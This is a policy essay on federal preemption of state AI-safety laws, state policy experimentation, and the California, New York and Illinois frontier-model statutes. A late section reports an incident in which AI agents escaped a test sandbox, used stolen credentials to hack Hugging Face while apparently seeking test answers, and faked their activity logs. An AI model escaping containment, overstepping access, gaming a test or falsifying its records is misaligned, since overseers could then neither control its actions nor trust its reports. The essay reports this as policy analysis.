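In the state that wants two audits a year, a developer would undergo no audits under the moratorium, one under the June and July texts, and two under either November text. The November total would rise to three if the state refused to count the federal audit toward its own requirement. The third audit would add cost and probably very little safety, so a well-drafted floor would let one audit satisfy both governments where their standards overlap.

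The July bill's savings clause also protects rules on government purchasing, so a state could get around the bar by refusing to buy AI systems from any developer that did not have two audits a year. A large state is a valuable customer, and a developer that wanted its business would have to agree to the audits. The state could not, however, fine a developer that chose not to sell to it.

The state rule requiring an audit every three years adds nothing for the largest companies, which already face a yearly federal audit. But a frontier developer that had spent $900 million on AI would fall below the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold and have no federal audit duty, so the state rule would be stronger for that company. If a statute displaced weaker state laws by comparing only how often each law requires audits, the company would escape both requirements. The comparison also has to include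 which companies each law covers.

### Which rule is stronger?

State and federal rules are easy to compare when they differ only in how many audits they require, but they often differ in kind. A state might require an audit every two years and choose the auditor itself, while federal law requires one every year and lets the developer choose. The state's rule removes the auditor's incentive to please the developer, and the federal rule catches problems sooner. It is not obvious which would protect the public better, and that may depend on how honest the auditors are.

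Definitions of harm cause similar trouble. A state could lower the FRONTIER Act's threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to ten but count only attacks with biological weapons. The state law would then cover smaller disasters than the federal law does, but fewer types.

The bill's test for acceptable risk, which weighs a model's benefits against its dangers, would be even harder to compare with a state's. If a state set a fixed limit on risk regardless of benefits, neither rule would be stronger in every case. The state would reject some very useful models that pass the federal test, and it would accept some nearly useless models that fail the federal test because even a small risk outweighs their benefits.

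A rule can increase one kind of protection while reducing another. If a state required developers to publish the security details that the FRONTIER Act lets them redact, researchers and voters would learn more, but so might someone planning to steal a model.

If the statute does not explain how to compare such rules, courts will have to decide how. A company would typically refuse to follow the state rule or sue to block it, and judges would have to weigh technical evidence about AI safety. Courts could disagree about similar laws, and a state might spend years defending a rule for technology that had already changed.

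### Ways to draft around the problem

Congress could ask a federal agency to decide which state laws remain valid. Under the electronic fund transfer statute, for example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can determine, at the request of a state or a bank, whether a state law gives consumers greater protection. An agency with technical staff could make these decisions faster and more consistently than the courts.

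But the agency would have power over the laws meant to make up for federal inaction. An administration that disliked state AI laws could find that they were not stronger, or never decide. The Commerce Department also might not be able to handle the work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill establishes the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions section, yet gives that official a long list of regulations to write. Judging the laws of 50 states would add a lot to that workload. Congress would also need to grant the power explicitly, because courts have become skeptical of agencies that read broad powers into general language, as Bullock notes about another part of the June draft.

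A waiver system would bar state rules by default but let states apply for permission, as California does for its car-emission standards under the Clean Air Act. This would give companies certainty, since no new state rule could take effect without federal approval. It would also turn the federal floor into a ceiling with exceptions. If the agency took 18 months to review each application, state responses to new dangers would be delayed by that long. Small states might not have the staff to apply.

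Congress could instead adopt a rule of dual compliance, under which a state law survives unless a company cannot obey both the state and federal laws. Nobody would have to decide which law was stronger. For example, a developer could meet both audit requirements by having one auditor review it every year and an auditor chosen by the state review it every two years. If the laws set different tests for acceptable risk, the developer could release only models that pass both.

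Dual compliance is a weak test because it would displace hardly any state law. A developer can usually satisfy two reporting laws by filing two reports, and could satisfy 50 by filing 50, whatever the cost. The test would also leave the redaction problem to the courts. If a state required developers to publish security details that federal law allowed them to withhold, they could comply with both laws by publishing the details. A court might still find that the state had obstructed a federal purpose, as the Supreme Court did in the airbag case, unless Congress had explicitly ruled out that argument.

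For a true floor, dual compliance is still the best starting point, because the other two methods let a reluctant federal agency hold up a state's law. Congress could reduce duplication by requiring states to accept a federal report or audit wherever it covers the same matters. It could also let the agency set aside a state rule that creates a specific security danger, such as a requirement to publish details that would help a thief. The agency would have to give its reasons, and a court would have to review them promptly.

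### Narrow preemption and the case for uniformity

In his 2025 article on AI federalism, Bullock argues that Congress should displace state laws one issue at a time, after it has decided how to regulate each issue federally. A federal law on the safety of frontier models, for example, would not justify displacing state laws on self-driving cars.

Bullock's main argument against a broad bar on state regulation is that nobody can predict which problems a new technology will create, or which level of government will handle them best. If Congress had barred states from regulating electricity soon after it reached people's homes, federal officials would have ended up licensing electricians and deciding which towns should bury their power lines. He also thinks a broad bar would weaken the pressure on Congress to write its own rules and keep people from seeing which state laws work.

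Even a short list of subjects needs careful drafting. Bullock praises a proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball that would combine national transparency rules with a three-year bar on state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. But he considers the mental-health category much too broad, because its wording would block many harmless local laws as well as the laws on AI therapy that Ball seems to have had in mind.

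Congress rarely passes laws, so fixing one problem at a time could leave bad state laws in place for years. Bullock accepts that some misguided laws would take effect, but argues that they would strengthen the case for preempting them, as Colorado's original AI Act did before it came into force. Colorado itself has since replaced that law, which suggests that states can also get rid of bad laws without preemption. Companies would still bear the costs of a bad law until it was preempted or replaced.

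The case for uniformity made by the sponsors of the June and July texts was strongest on catastrophic risk, because a stolen or uncontrollable model could hurt people anywhere in the country. Trahan's office argued that the federal government could run transparency and auditing rules better than the states, and that a national standard would not depend on one enforcer because state attorneys general would help enforce it.

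There was a political reason too. President Trump had demanded "one Federal Standard" in November 2025, and Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that displacing state laws would require support from both parties. Obernolte, who had backed the 2025 moratorium, accepted real federal duties in the June draft, and Trahan accepted broad preemption in return. Trahan's November revision allows stronger state laws, which removes much of what Obernolte gained.

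The argument about catastrophic risk justifies a national minimum, but it is a much weaker reason to stop states from adding requirements, at least on the subjects the July bill covers. A second audit in California would cost a developer money, but the developer could still sell the same model in Ohio. Uniformity matters more for rules about the model itself, because two states could demand incompatible changes to a product that is the same everywhere. Yet the July clause is clearest about audits and reports, and barely addresses rules on whether a developer may release a model at all. If Congress wants a ceiling anywhere in frontier AI, it would make more sense to put it on model design and let states add audit and reporting requirements.

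### The three-year sunset

A sunset clause ends a law, or its preemption of state law, on a set date. Trahan's office defended the one in the June draft as a way to force Congress to revisit the subject after three more years of court decisions and technical change. The July bill has no sunset on its preemption, so the sponsors in effect exchanged a broad, temporary bar for a narrow, permanent one. Someone concerned mainly with child safety would have good reason to prefer the July bill, but someone who mainly wanted states to experiment with audits might prefer to wait three years for the June draft's bar to expire.

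Three years is a long time in AI. ChatGPT had been public for slightly less than that when Bullock wrote in November 2025. He suggested that two years might be short enough for narrowly defined subjects.

A temporary bar can become permanent. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 began as a three-year ban on certain state and local taxes. Congress extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016. That may have been good policy, and Bullock cites the law as a sensible use of preemption, but states should not count on getting their powers back on the date a statute sets.

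The June draft had a less obvious flaw. Its federal rules on transparency, incident reporting and independent verification would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). This would have given both sides a reason to negotiate, because companies would fear the return of differing state laws and safety advocates would fear losing the federal duties. But if negotiations failed, the federal rules would lapse. California, New York and Illinois could probably enforce their old laws again if they had kept them on the books, but states that had relied on the federal system would have no such laws to enforce.

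Letting only the preemption expire would be safer. If Congress did nothing, the federal duties would continue and states could add to them. Companies that wanted to keep a single national standard would have to persuade Congress to renew the preemption, and by then lawmakers would have some evidence of how well the federal rules had worked.

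## When state experiments produce knowledge: the theory and its tests

A federal floor lets states add their own rules, and a common reason for allowing this is that the whole country might learn from the results. Several states try different rules for the same problem, someone records what happens in each, and other states or Congress then adopt the rule that worked best.

Each step can fail. If ten states pass the same model bill, researchers have only one rule to study. If the rules differ, someone still has to measure the same outcome in every state. Suppose one state requires employers to audit their hiring software for bias and its neighbor does not. To find out whether the audits help, a researcher would need to know how often equally qualified applicants from different groups got interviews in both states, before and after the law took effect. Otherwise, a change in the local job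 market could look like an effect of the law.

Spillovers, the effects of one state's rule on people or companies outside that state, can also spoil the comparison. If the software company responds to the audits by fixing its product everywhere, applicants in the neighboring state benefit too. The researcher then finds no difference between the two states and might wrongly conclude that the audits did nothing.

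Finally, lawmakers elsewhere have to be willing to change their minds in response to the evidence. In *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, Wiseman and Owen place policy experiments on a continuum of rigor, based partly on how well they control for other possible causes of a result. Other states can learn little from a law that nobody evaluates, even if the law is good.

### Why a state might wait for its neighbors

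The economist Wallace Oates, who wrote the influential *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), argued that local governments can fit their services to local tastes and that having many governments leads to more experimentation. Other economists, including Cai and Treisman in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (2007), have questioned the claim about experimentation. Their doubts start from the fact that one state's results are useful to all the others.

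Suppose that testing a new rule costs a state 10 and that the knowledge gained is worth 1 to each of the 50 states. The country would gain 50 for a cost of 10. But the state that runs the test pays 10 and gets back 1, so each state would rather free-ride, which means waiting for another state to pay, and no state runs the test.

A federal grant can fix this. If Congress pays the testing state 9.5 and raises the money equally from all 50 states, each state contributes 0.19. The testing state ends up 0.31 ahead and every other state 0.81 ahead. Eleven states could also split the cost at about 0.91 each, but each would do better to stay out if the others went ahead without it.

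Paying only for the evaluation may be enough when a state wants the law anyway. Suppose the rule itself costs 6 of the 10 and the state's residents value its protection at 7. The state will pass the law without help, but it has no reason to spend another 4 to measure results that are worth 1 to it. A federal agency that paid the 4 would give the country knowledge worth 50. AI regulation is probably closer to this case, since states are already passing AI laws without a federal grant to test them and are likely to leave the results unmeasured.

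Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, worked out when free-riding outweighs the advantages of having many governments. In his basic model, two regions choose between a policy with known results and a new one with uncertain results, and each can observe the other's results before choosing again. A central government faces the same choice but must use one policy in both regions. Unless the new policy initially looks extremely good or bad, the central government experiments more only when the policy would work out very similarly in both regions. Each region can then learn more from its neighbor's results, so it has more reason to wait. Adding regions strengthens this incentive. But separate governments can do better when there are several new policies to try, because the central government can test only one at a time and a region learns more by trying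 something its neighbor has not.

By this reasoning, tests of frontier models are a poor subject for state experiments, since a test that exposes a dangerous capability in California should expose it in Illinois too. Rules on AI in classrooms are a better subject, because schools differ and there are many plausible rules to compare. But the central government in Strumpf's model is more rigid than a real one has to be, since Congress could pay for different pilots in different places.

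Rose-Ackerman (1980) argued in *Risk Taking and Reelection* that officeholders seeking reelection have reasons to avoid risky experiments. A governor can lose the next election over a failed policy, while a cautious governor can copy a successful one later. *On the Incentives to Experiment in Federations* (2005) counters that a state politician who hopes for federal office may try new policies to show voters their ability, which could produce more innovation than a single national government would.

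The evidence for Rose-Ackerman's argument is mixed. Bernecker, Boyer and Gathmann (2021), in *The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation*, studied state welfare reforms from 1978 to 2007. Governors who could not run again experimented more than those seeking reelection, as she would expect. But governors with little electoral support also experimented more than popular ones, so a risk of losing does not always make politicians cautious.

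### Why states may test the wrong rules

Free-riding can affect which rules states test, as well as how many. Callander and Harstad (2015), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, modeled two states that want somewhat different policies. Each state picks a design and decides whether to pay for a test. Once both results are known, each state keeps its own design or adopts the other's. The further a design is from what a state wants, the worse off that state is using it.

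Both states would gain from testing designs that lie between their preferences, because a state whose test failed could then adopt the other's design with little sacrifice. But a state that tests something its neighbor would like gives the neighbor a reason to skip its own test. So when their preferences are moderately close, each state chooses a design even further from its neighbor's preference than its own ideal, to push the neighbor into experimenting.

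The distortion can be large. In an example from Callander and Harstad's 2013 working paper, a test has a one-in-three chance of success and costs a quarter of what success is worth. A successful design is worth nothing to a state if it is one point away from that state's preference. When the two states' preferences are 0.3 points apart, the best distance between the tested designs is about 0.17 points under the model's equations, but the states choose designs about 0.83 points apart.

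Now suppose that both states expect a central government to impose one of the two policies on everyone after the tests. Neither wants to be stuck with the other's failure, so each has more reason to run its own test and less need to choose an extreme design to make the other run one. They also compete to have their own design chosen, which Callander and Harstad call a "policy tournament". In the example, the tested designs end up about 0.56 apart, and the states are better off on average even though one has to give up its own policy. State officials do seem to want their policies adopted nationally. Governing's *State Laboratories and National Policy Reforms* reports that they often join advocacy groups to push for this.

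This argument for central control is weaker than it first appears. With many states, the model favors eventual national adoption only if each test's chance of success is less than one divided by the number of states. For 50 states, that is 2 percent, and legislators presumably expect better odds when they pass a law. Callander and Harstad also assume that the central government makes everyone use the same policy, like a federal ceiling. A federal floor that rose to match a successful state's rule would let other states keep stricter rules that were working.

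Payments do better in the model. If a state that copies a policy has to pay the state that tested it, a payment of the right size produces the best outcome for both without a central takeover. But the easier it is to copy a neighbor's success, the more tempting it is to wait for it. Publishing every state's findings could therefore discourage experiments, although this matters less if states have their own reasons to pass laws or receive grants for evaluating them.

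### Do states copy what works?

The spread of a law from state to state does not prove that anyone learned from it. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) explains that a state may start a lottery because its residents are crossing the border to buy tickets, or lawmakers may copy a policy because it was popular with voters elsewhere. Strumpf notes that ten states copied a 1931 California trade law word for word, including two serious typographical errors.

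Some of the best evidence of real learning comes from the Children's Health Insurance Program, which Congress created in 1997 to cover children in low-income families. In *States as Policy Laboratories*, Volden (2006) compared pairs of states to study the changes they made to their programs from 1998 to 2001. He counted a possible case of imitation whenever one state adopted a feature, such as a waiting period or an income limit, that the other already had the year before (as described in Gilardi and Füglister 2008, *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States*). He then looked at which states others moved toward.

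States were more likely to come to resemble those with successful programs. Evidence of success mattered most for changes that cut costs and for changes made by legislatures rather than agencies. Gilardi and Füglister point out that the method cannot measure influence directly, so two states may sometimes have made the same change independently. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if lawmakers were paying attention to results.

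The program also gave states unusually good conditions for learning. They shared a goal, the federal government paid most of the cost, and states had to report on their progress. States regulating AI currently have none of these advantages.

*Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) is a much broader study with less encouraging results. It followed 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020, on subjects from guns to education. For each year, it estimated how a state's chance of adopting a policy depended on which other states had already adopted it. The table, converted from some of these results, shows how much higher a state's odds of adoption are when similar states have adopted a policy far more often than chance would predict, compared with when they have adopted it about as often as other states.

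| States that had already adopted the policy | Increase in odds, 1970s | Increase in odds, 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby states | 43% | 52% |
| States with similar presidential votes | 11% | 62% |
| States run by the same party | No consistent effect before 2000 | 90% |

The last row applies to states where one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers. The importance of party control barely changed when DellaVigna and Kim accounted for public opinion and migration between states, so similar voters do not explain it. They also found that, from 1990 to 2020, after one party gained full control of a state, the state's yearly chance of adopting a policy that leaned that party's way rose by about 2 percentage points, while neutral policies saw no increase. There was no such partisan effect from 1950 to 1989.

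DellaVigna and Kim could not judge how well most of the 602 policies worked. In a smaller group that economists had evaluated, they found that party politics had come to matter for the spread of both effective and ineffective policies. This suggests that a good result in California may not persuade lawmakers in Texas, though it doesn't rule out that evidence has some influence. In a simulation using patterns from the 1990s, a new California policy spread mostly through the West. With patterns from the 2010s, it spread to Oregon, Washington and the Democratic Northeast, and became less likely to reach Utah or Arizona.

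Federal grants can solve the free-riding problem, but they do not always overcome partisanship. Under the Affordable Care Act, the federal government at first paid the full cost of extending Medicaid, the public health insurance program, to more low-income adults, and later paid 90 percent. Republican states were slower to accept, although a larger share of their residents stood to benefit. When Medicaid began in 1966, also with generous federal funding, nearly every state joined within four years, and a state's politics did not predict when it joined.

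Volden's study covers the years just before party control became so important. It shows that states can learn from each other under good conditions, but it is risky to assume they will do so today on a subject that divides the parties.

### When a successful pilot misleads

A central government that runs its own pilots can avoid some of these problems, but it may misread the results. Since the 1980s, China has tested policies in selected places before deciding whether to extend them nationwide. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) used 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 of these experiments.

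More than 80 percent of the experiments took place in areas that were economically better off than the places not chosen. Politicians' incentives accounted for nearly half of this bias. Local officials hoping for promotion were keener to take part, and ministers' political ties influenced where the experiments took place. Local governments also spent almost 5 percent more on the policy area during a trial, but not when the policy went national.

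The central government did not fully correct for these advantages. If a test site received a windfall from land sales, the policy being tested there was more likely to become national, although the windfall had nothing to do with the policy's quality. Places that resembled the test sites benefited more from the national policy than other places did.

American states choose their own laws, so the same pressures may not apply. Wang and Yang note that the states leading policy innovation in the United States show little of this bias. But DellaVigna and Kim found that California had introduced more new policies than any other state, and California has more staff and AI expertise than most. A reporting system that works there might fail in a state where one lawyer handles every technology case. Before Congress adopts a state's rule, it would make sense to try the rule in a state with less staff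 and expertise.

### Critics of the laboratories, and an older answer

Tyler and Gerken (2021), in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, argue that states acting alone are poorly placed to experiment because they have scarce resources, can free-ride and often face the wrong incentives. National networks of advocacy groups and other outside organizations do much of the work instead. They write model bills, supply supporting research and pressure legislators. Tyler and Gerken want courts to set ground rules for competition between these networks instead of trying to protect state autonomy.

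This account would help explain why laws now spread along party lines. It also gives more reason to doubt the evidence, since a group that has campaigned for a law in ten states has little reason to advertise that the law failed in the first one. But a national network can solve part of the free-riding problem by paying to develop a policy once and offering it to every state.

The legal scholar Michael Livermore, in *The Perils of Experimentation* (2017), objects that some of what people learn from state experiments is harmful. They learn which policies improve people's lives, but also which campaign methods and political tactics succeed. An AI company could discover in one legislature that a certain exemption attracts no attention and then ask for it in 20 others, in which case the knowledge gained from more experiments would make laws worse.

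In *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (1998), Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel proposed a way to organize experiments that answers some of these criticisms. Under their approach, the central government sets broad goals and lets local bodies decide how to pursue them. In return, those bodies must report their results in a comparable form. The central government uses the reports to revise its minimum standards based on what the best performers achieve.

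Congress might require companies that use AI hiring software to have it audited every year, and let states decide who picks the auditor. Every auditor would report the faults it found to a federal agency in the same format. If auditors chosen by the state kept finding serious faults that company-chosen auditors missed, the agency could bar companies in every state from choosing their own auditors.

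Under this arrangement, the agency would raise the minimum for both California and Texas, whether or not Texas chose to copy California. But a reluctant administration could ignore the reports or lower the minimum. Dorf and Sabel's design therefore moves the partisan problem from 50 legislatures to Washington. If states kept the power to exceed the minimum, they could at least act on the published results themselves.

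### Turning a state AI law into an experiment

In *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, Frazier (2025) complains that many so-called policy experiments are permanent laws. In his view, a genuine experiment starts with a clear problem and a testable prediction, followed by a policy change, data collection, analysis and ideally a repeat of the test. He wants states to set measurable goals in advance and give each law a sunset clause, so that legislators have to look at the results before renewing it.

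Frazier also worries about spillovers from state rules on training, since developers do not train a separate model for each state. Gerken and Dawson, in *Living Under Someone Else's Law*, defend spillovers between states as an essential part of democracy. They may be right about democracy, but spillovers still keep evaluators from comparing states that have the rule with states that don't.

Frazier's draft statute would leave states free to regulate how people use AI within their borders. For three years it would bar them from regulating how developers train and distribute models, unless the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) granted a waiver. To get a waiver, a state would have to show a local need, limit the effects on other states and collect data on its law's results. The state's law would expire after 18 months unless the state renewed it with a new waiver.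 NIST could give states grants for evaluation, and Frazier would also have it run a national clearinghouse to compare their findings.

The grants and common measurements deal directly with the free-riding problem. The waiver rules are less convincing. A state's law could not simply duplicate efforts under way elsewhere, yet repeating a test is part of Frazier's own definition of an experiment. All waivers would also end with the three-year bar. If one state applied on the first day and NIST took about four months to approve its law, the trial would finish in month 22. A second state that waited for the results before applying could start in about month 26 and would have only ten months.

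The draft also puts its strictest requirements on the laws that are hardest to compare. By Frazier's own account, a state cannot confine a training rule to its borders, so few training rules could qualify for a waiver. Rules on the use of AI are easier to compare, but for these the draft only encourages states to include end dates and study the effects. Congress could improve the draft by offering evaluation grants for these laws too, if states publish their results.

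Rules on catastrophic risk are also hard to test because the outcome that matters most is very rare. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year and a state's rule halves it, the chance of avoiding one for ten years rises from about 90 percent to about 95 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the rule worked.

States could still learn whether auditors find faults, how quickly developers fix them and what the audits cost. But outside researchers would need access to the records, and the July FRONTIER Act would keep incident reports confidential.

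Common decisions are much easier to study. If a state required a doctor to review every health-insurance claim that an AI system flagged for rejection, it could count rejections, delays and successful appeals within months. It could compare these numbers with those in a neighboring state where insurers used the same software without that review.

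## What state AI laws have shown so far

By December 2026, state AI laws had shown a lot about what legislatures will pass, governors will sign and companies will accept, but very little about whether such laws reduce harm. Some of the political lessons were already out of date.

The evidence comes from two groups of laws. California, New York and Illinois have regulated frontier models, and more states have regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring software and companion chatbots.

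### The bill California rejected

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have been the country's first AI safety law. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million in computing power, along with some fine-tuned versions. Developers would have had to determine whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and maintain a "kill switch", according to Mission Local. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and operators of large computing clusters would have had to verify their customers' identities.

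This was stricter than anything under discussion in Europe. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that negotiators of the EU's AI Act never considered a mandatory shutdown power or duties for computing providers.

Eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill addressed "hypothetical" concerns. OpenAI's leaders also opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later also concentrates on the biggest companies, although his objection seemed to support a broader bill.

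Newsom then asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, for advice. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), favored transparency, outside evaluation of models and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener used it in writing a milder bill, SB 53.

### What survived in three states

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment to it in March 2026. The act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

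| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used outside evaluators | Same as California | Every year |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
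| Size test for the main duties | $100 million of computing power for one model | $500 million in annual company revenue | Same as California | Also a company revenue test |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and some contractors | Some employees | None | Employees |

All three enacted laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The 72-hour figure for Illinois comes from the Future of Privacy Forum, but CSIS lists 15 days.

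California legislators added an outside audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York's first version also required outside audits, but the state dropped the requirement after fierce opposition. It also dropped a rule against releasing models that posed too great a risk. Only Illinois kept the audit requirement, and the first audits are not due until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

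The change in the size test affects which dangers the laws can reach. SB 1047 used a model's cost, while the later laws use the company's revenue, so like the FRONTIER Act they can miss a well-funded laboratory with few sales. New York's first version also covered some cheap models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. Legislators probably wrote that provision with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in mind, but they removed it.

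California gave up a way to fix such gaps quickly. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Under the final law, a state agency can only send the legislature recommended changes each year.

California kept whistleblower protections but weakened them. The July version of the bill covered contractors as well as employees, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Employees who qualify can sue over retaliation and recover legal fees. CSIS calls New York's decision to drop whistleblower protections a missed opportunity, since they cost little and can give early warning.

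*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes much of this to industry lobbying. California also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law*. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later violations. But the final SB 53 broadened the definition of a catastrophe by lowering the number of deaths required from 100 to 50, and the other two states followed.

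### Nine frameworks compared

CSIS compared SB 1047 and the three enacted laws with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the commitments AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a model framework Anthropic wrote for legislators. The comparison runs to June 2026.

All nine frameworks require developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version of it, assess the risks of their models, and take measures to reduce those risks. Nearly all also call for security against theft, and most protect whistleblowers.

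The frameworks differ much more on what they cover. Some apply only to developers, while Illinois and Michigan also put duties on outside evaluators. The EU's main threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American one. By one set of public estimates in May 2026, lowering the American threshold to that level would have added about fifteen models to the three already above it. The EU also counts large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights among the risks. Under its rules a single death can be a serious incident, while the American laws concentrate on disasters that kill or injure dozens of people.

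CSIS concludes from this history that states have worked as laboratories, because the strictest bills failed, more moderate ones became law, and Congress can build on the result. Federal drafts have borrowed heavily from SB 53. But the experiment CSIS describes tested political support for the bills, not their effects. SB 1047 never took effect, so it could not prevent harm or impose the costs its critics predicted.

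The agreement among the nine frameworks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they did not develop independently. CSIS notes that many of the same companies, academics and advocacy groups worked on the American bills and the European code. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the code. CSIS suggests that once California had settled on a less controversial text, other states followed it. New York's March amendment brought its law close to California's, in what IAPP calls the "Sacramento Effect". The amendment was introduced in the same month that California's law, SB 53, took effect, before there was time to see how the law performed.

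So far, Democrats control the government in all three states that have enacted these laws, which fits DellaVigna and Kim's findings about how policies now spread. A Republican, Representative Sarah Lightner, sponsored Michigan's bill (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but it was not close to passing when CSIS wrote.

AEI's October 2026 report on the three laws defends their moderation on its merits, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A year earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 sets no minimum safeguards, does not stop a company from releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, and would be hard to keep up to date. AEI is right that detailed safety rules can become outdated, but so can transparency rules, because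 they have to define what a company must disclose. California's definition of a reportable incident became a problem within seven months.

### The incident that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test measured hacking ability, so OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the test environment to the outside. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, then used stolen credentials, among other methods, to break into Hugging Face. They appear to have been looking for the test's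 answers.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack to the state. The law covers incidents that injure or kill people, other harm from a catastrophic risk, and some dangerous deception by models, except during evaluations. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which resembles the deception the law is meant to cover, but they did so during a test.

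Legislators had argued about whether companies should have 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident. The deadline made no difference in this case because the law did not count the break-in as a reportable incident. New York and Illinois have shorter deadlines, but the Future of Privacy Forum describes their definitions as similar to California's, so their laws might not cover a similar break-in either.

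Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He may be right, but a report to the state would not have prevented it, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. The case for SB 1047's audits is stronger. OpenAI chose to admit outside investigators from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research but limited them to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity weeks earlier. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards or response had worked. A legal duty to undergo audits would give the company less power to set such limits. Even so, an annual audit could easily have missed the flaw before July.

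The hack made stronger AI rules politically possible in California. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He had also signed two laws on outside auditors: SB 813, which sets up a system of independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. Neither law yet requires any company to have an audit, and the register does not have to be fully running until 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*).

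In November a report for the governor went beyond SB 1047. It recommends safety standards written by the state, mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and state powers to order an immediate shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In December a California bill, the Assure Act, proposed putting outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026).

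None of this is law, and companies may get it weakened, as they did with SB 53. But it undermines the conclusion that strong frontier rules cannot pass. CSIS had found that the kill switch lacked support among the people who shape these bills, but five months later the governor who had vetoed it was promoting a stronger version. Legislators changed their minds because of an accident in a company's test, not because anyone had compared the results of different state laws.

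California responded quickly. Four months after the hack, it had detailed recommendations for a new law, while Congress had only bills. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, nevertheless said they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna still thinks the federal government should do the regulating.

### Do companies follow SB 53?

SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Many already had such frameworks. Brookings observes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claimed to do, so it mainly makes their promises enforceable. How much that helps depends on what the companies promised.

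As Bullock observed, xAI satisfies the law with a bare, general framework. In August 2025, before SB 53 passed, it had published a framework that clearly ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. If a company did the same thing today, it might face a fine, and the easiest way to avoid that risk would be to write a vaguer limit.

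OpenAI has already defended a release by relying on unclear wording in its own framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required for a model with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the episode embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

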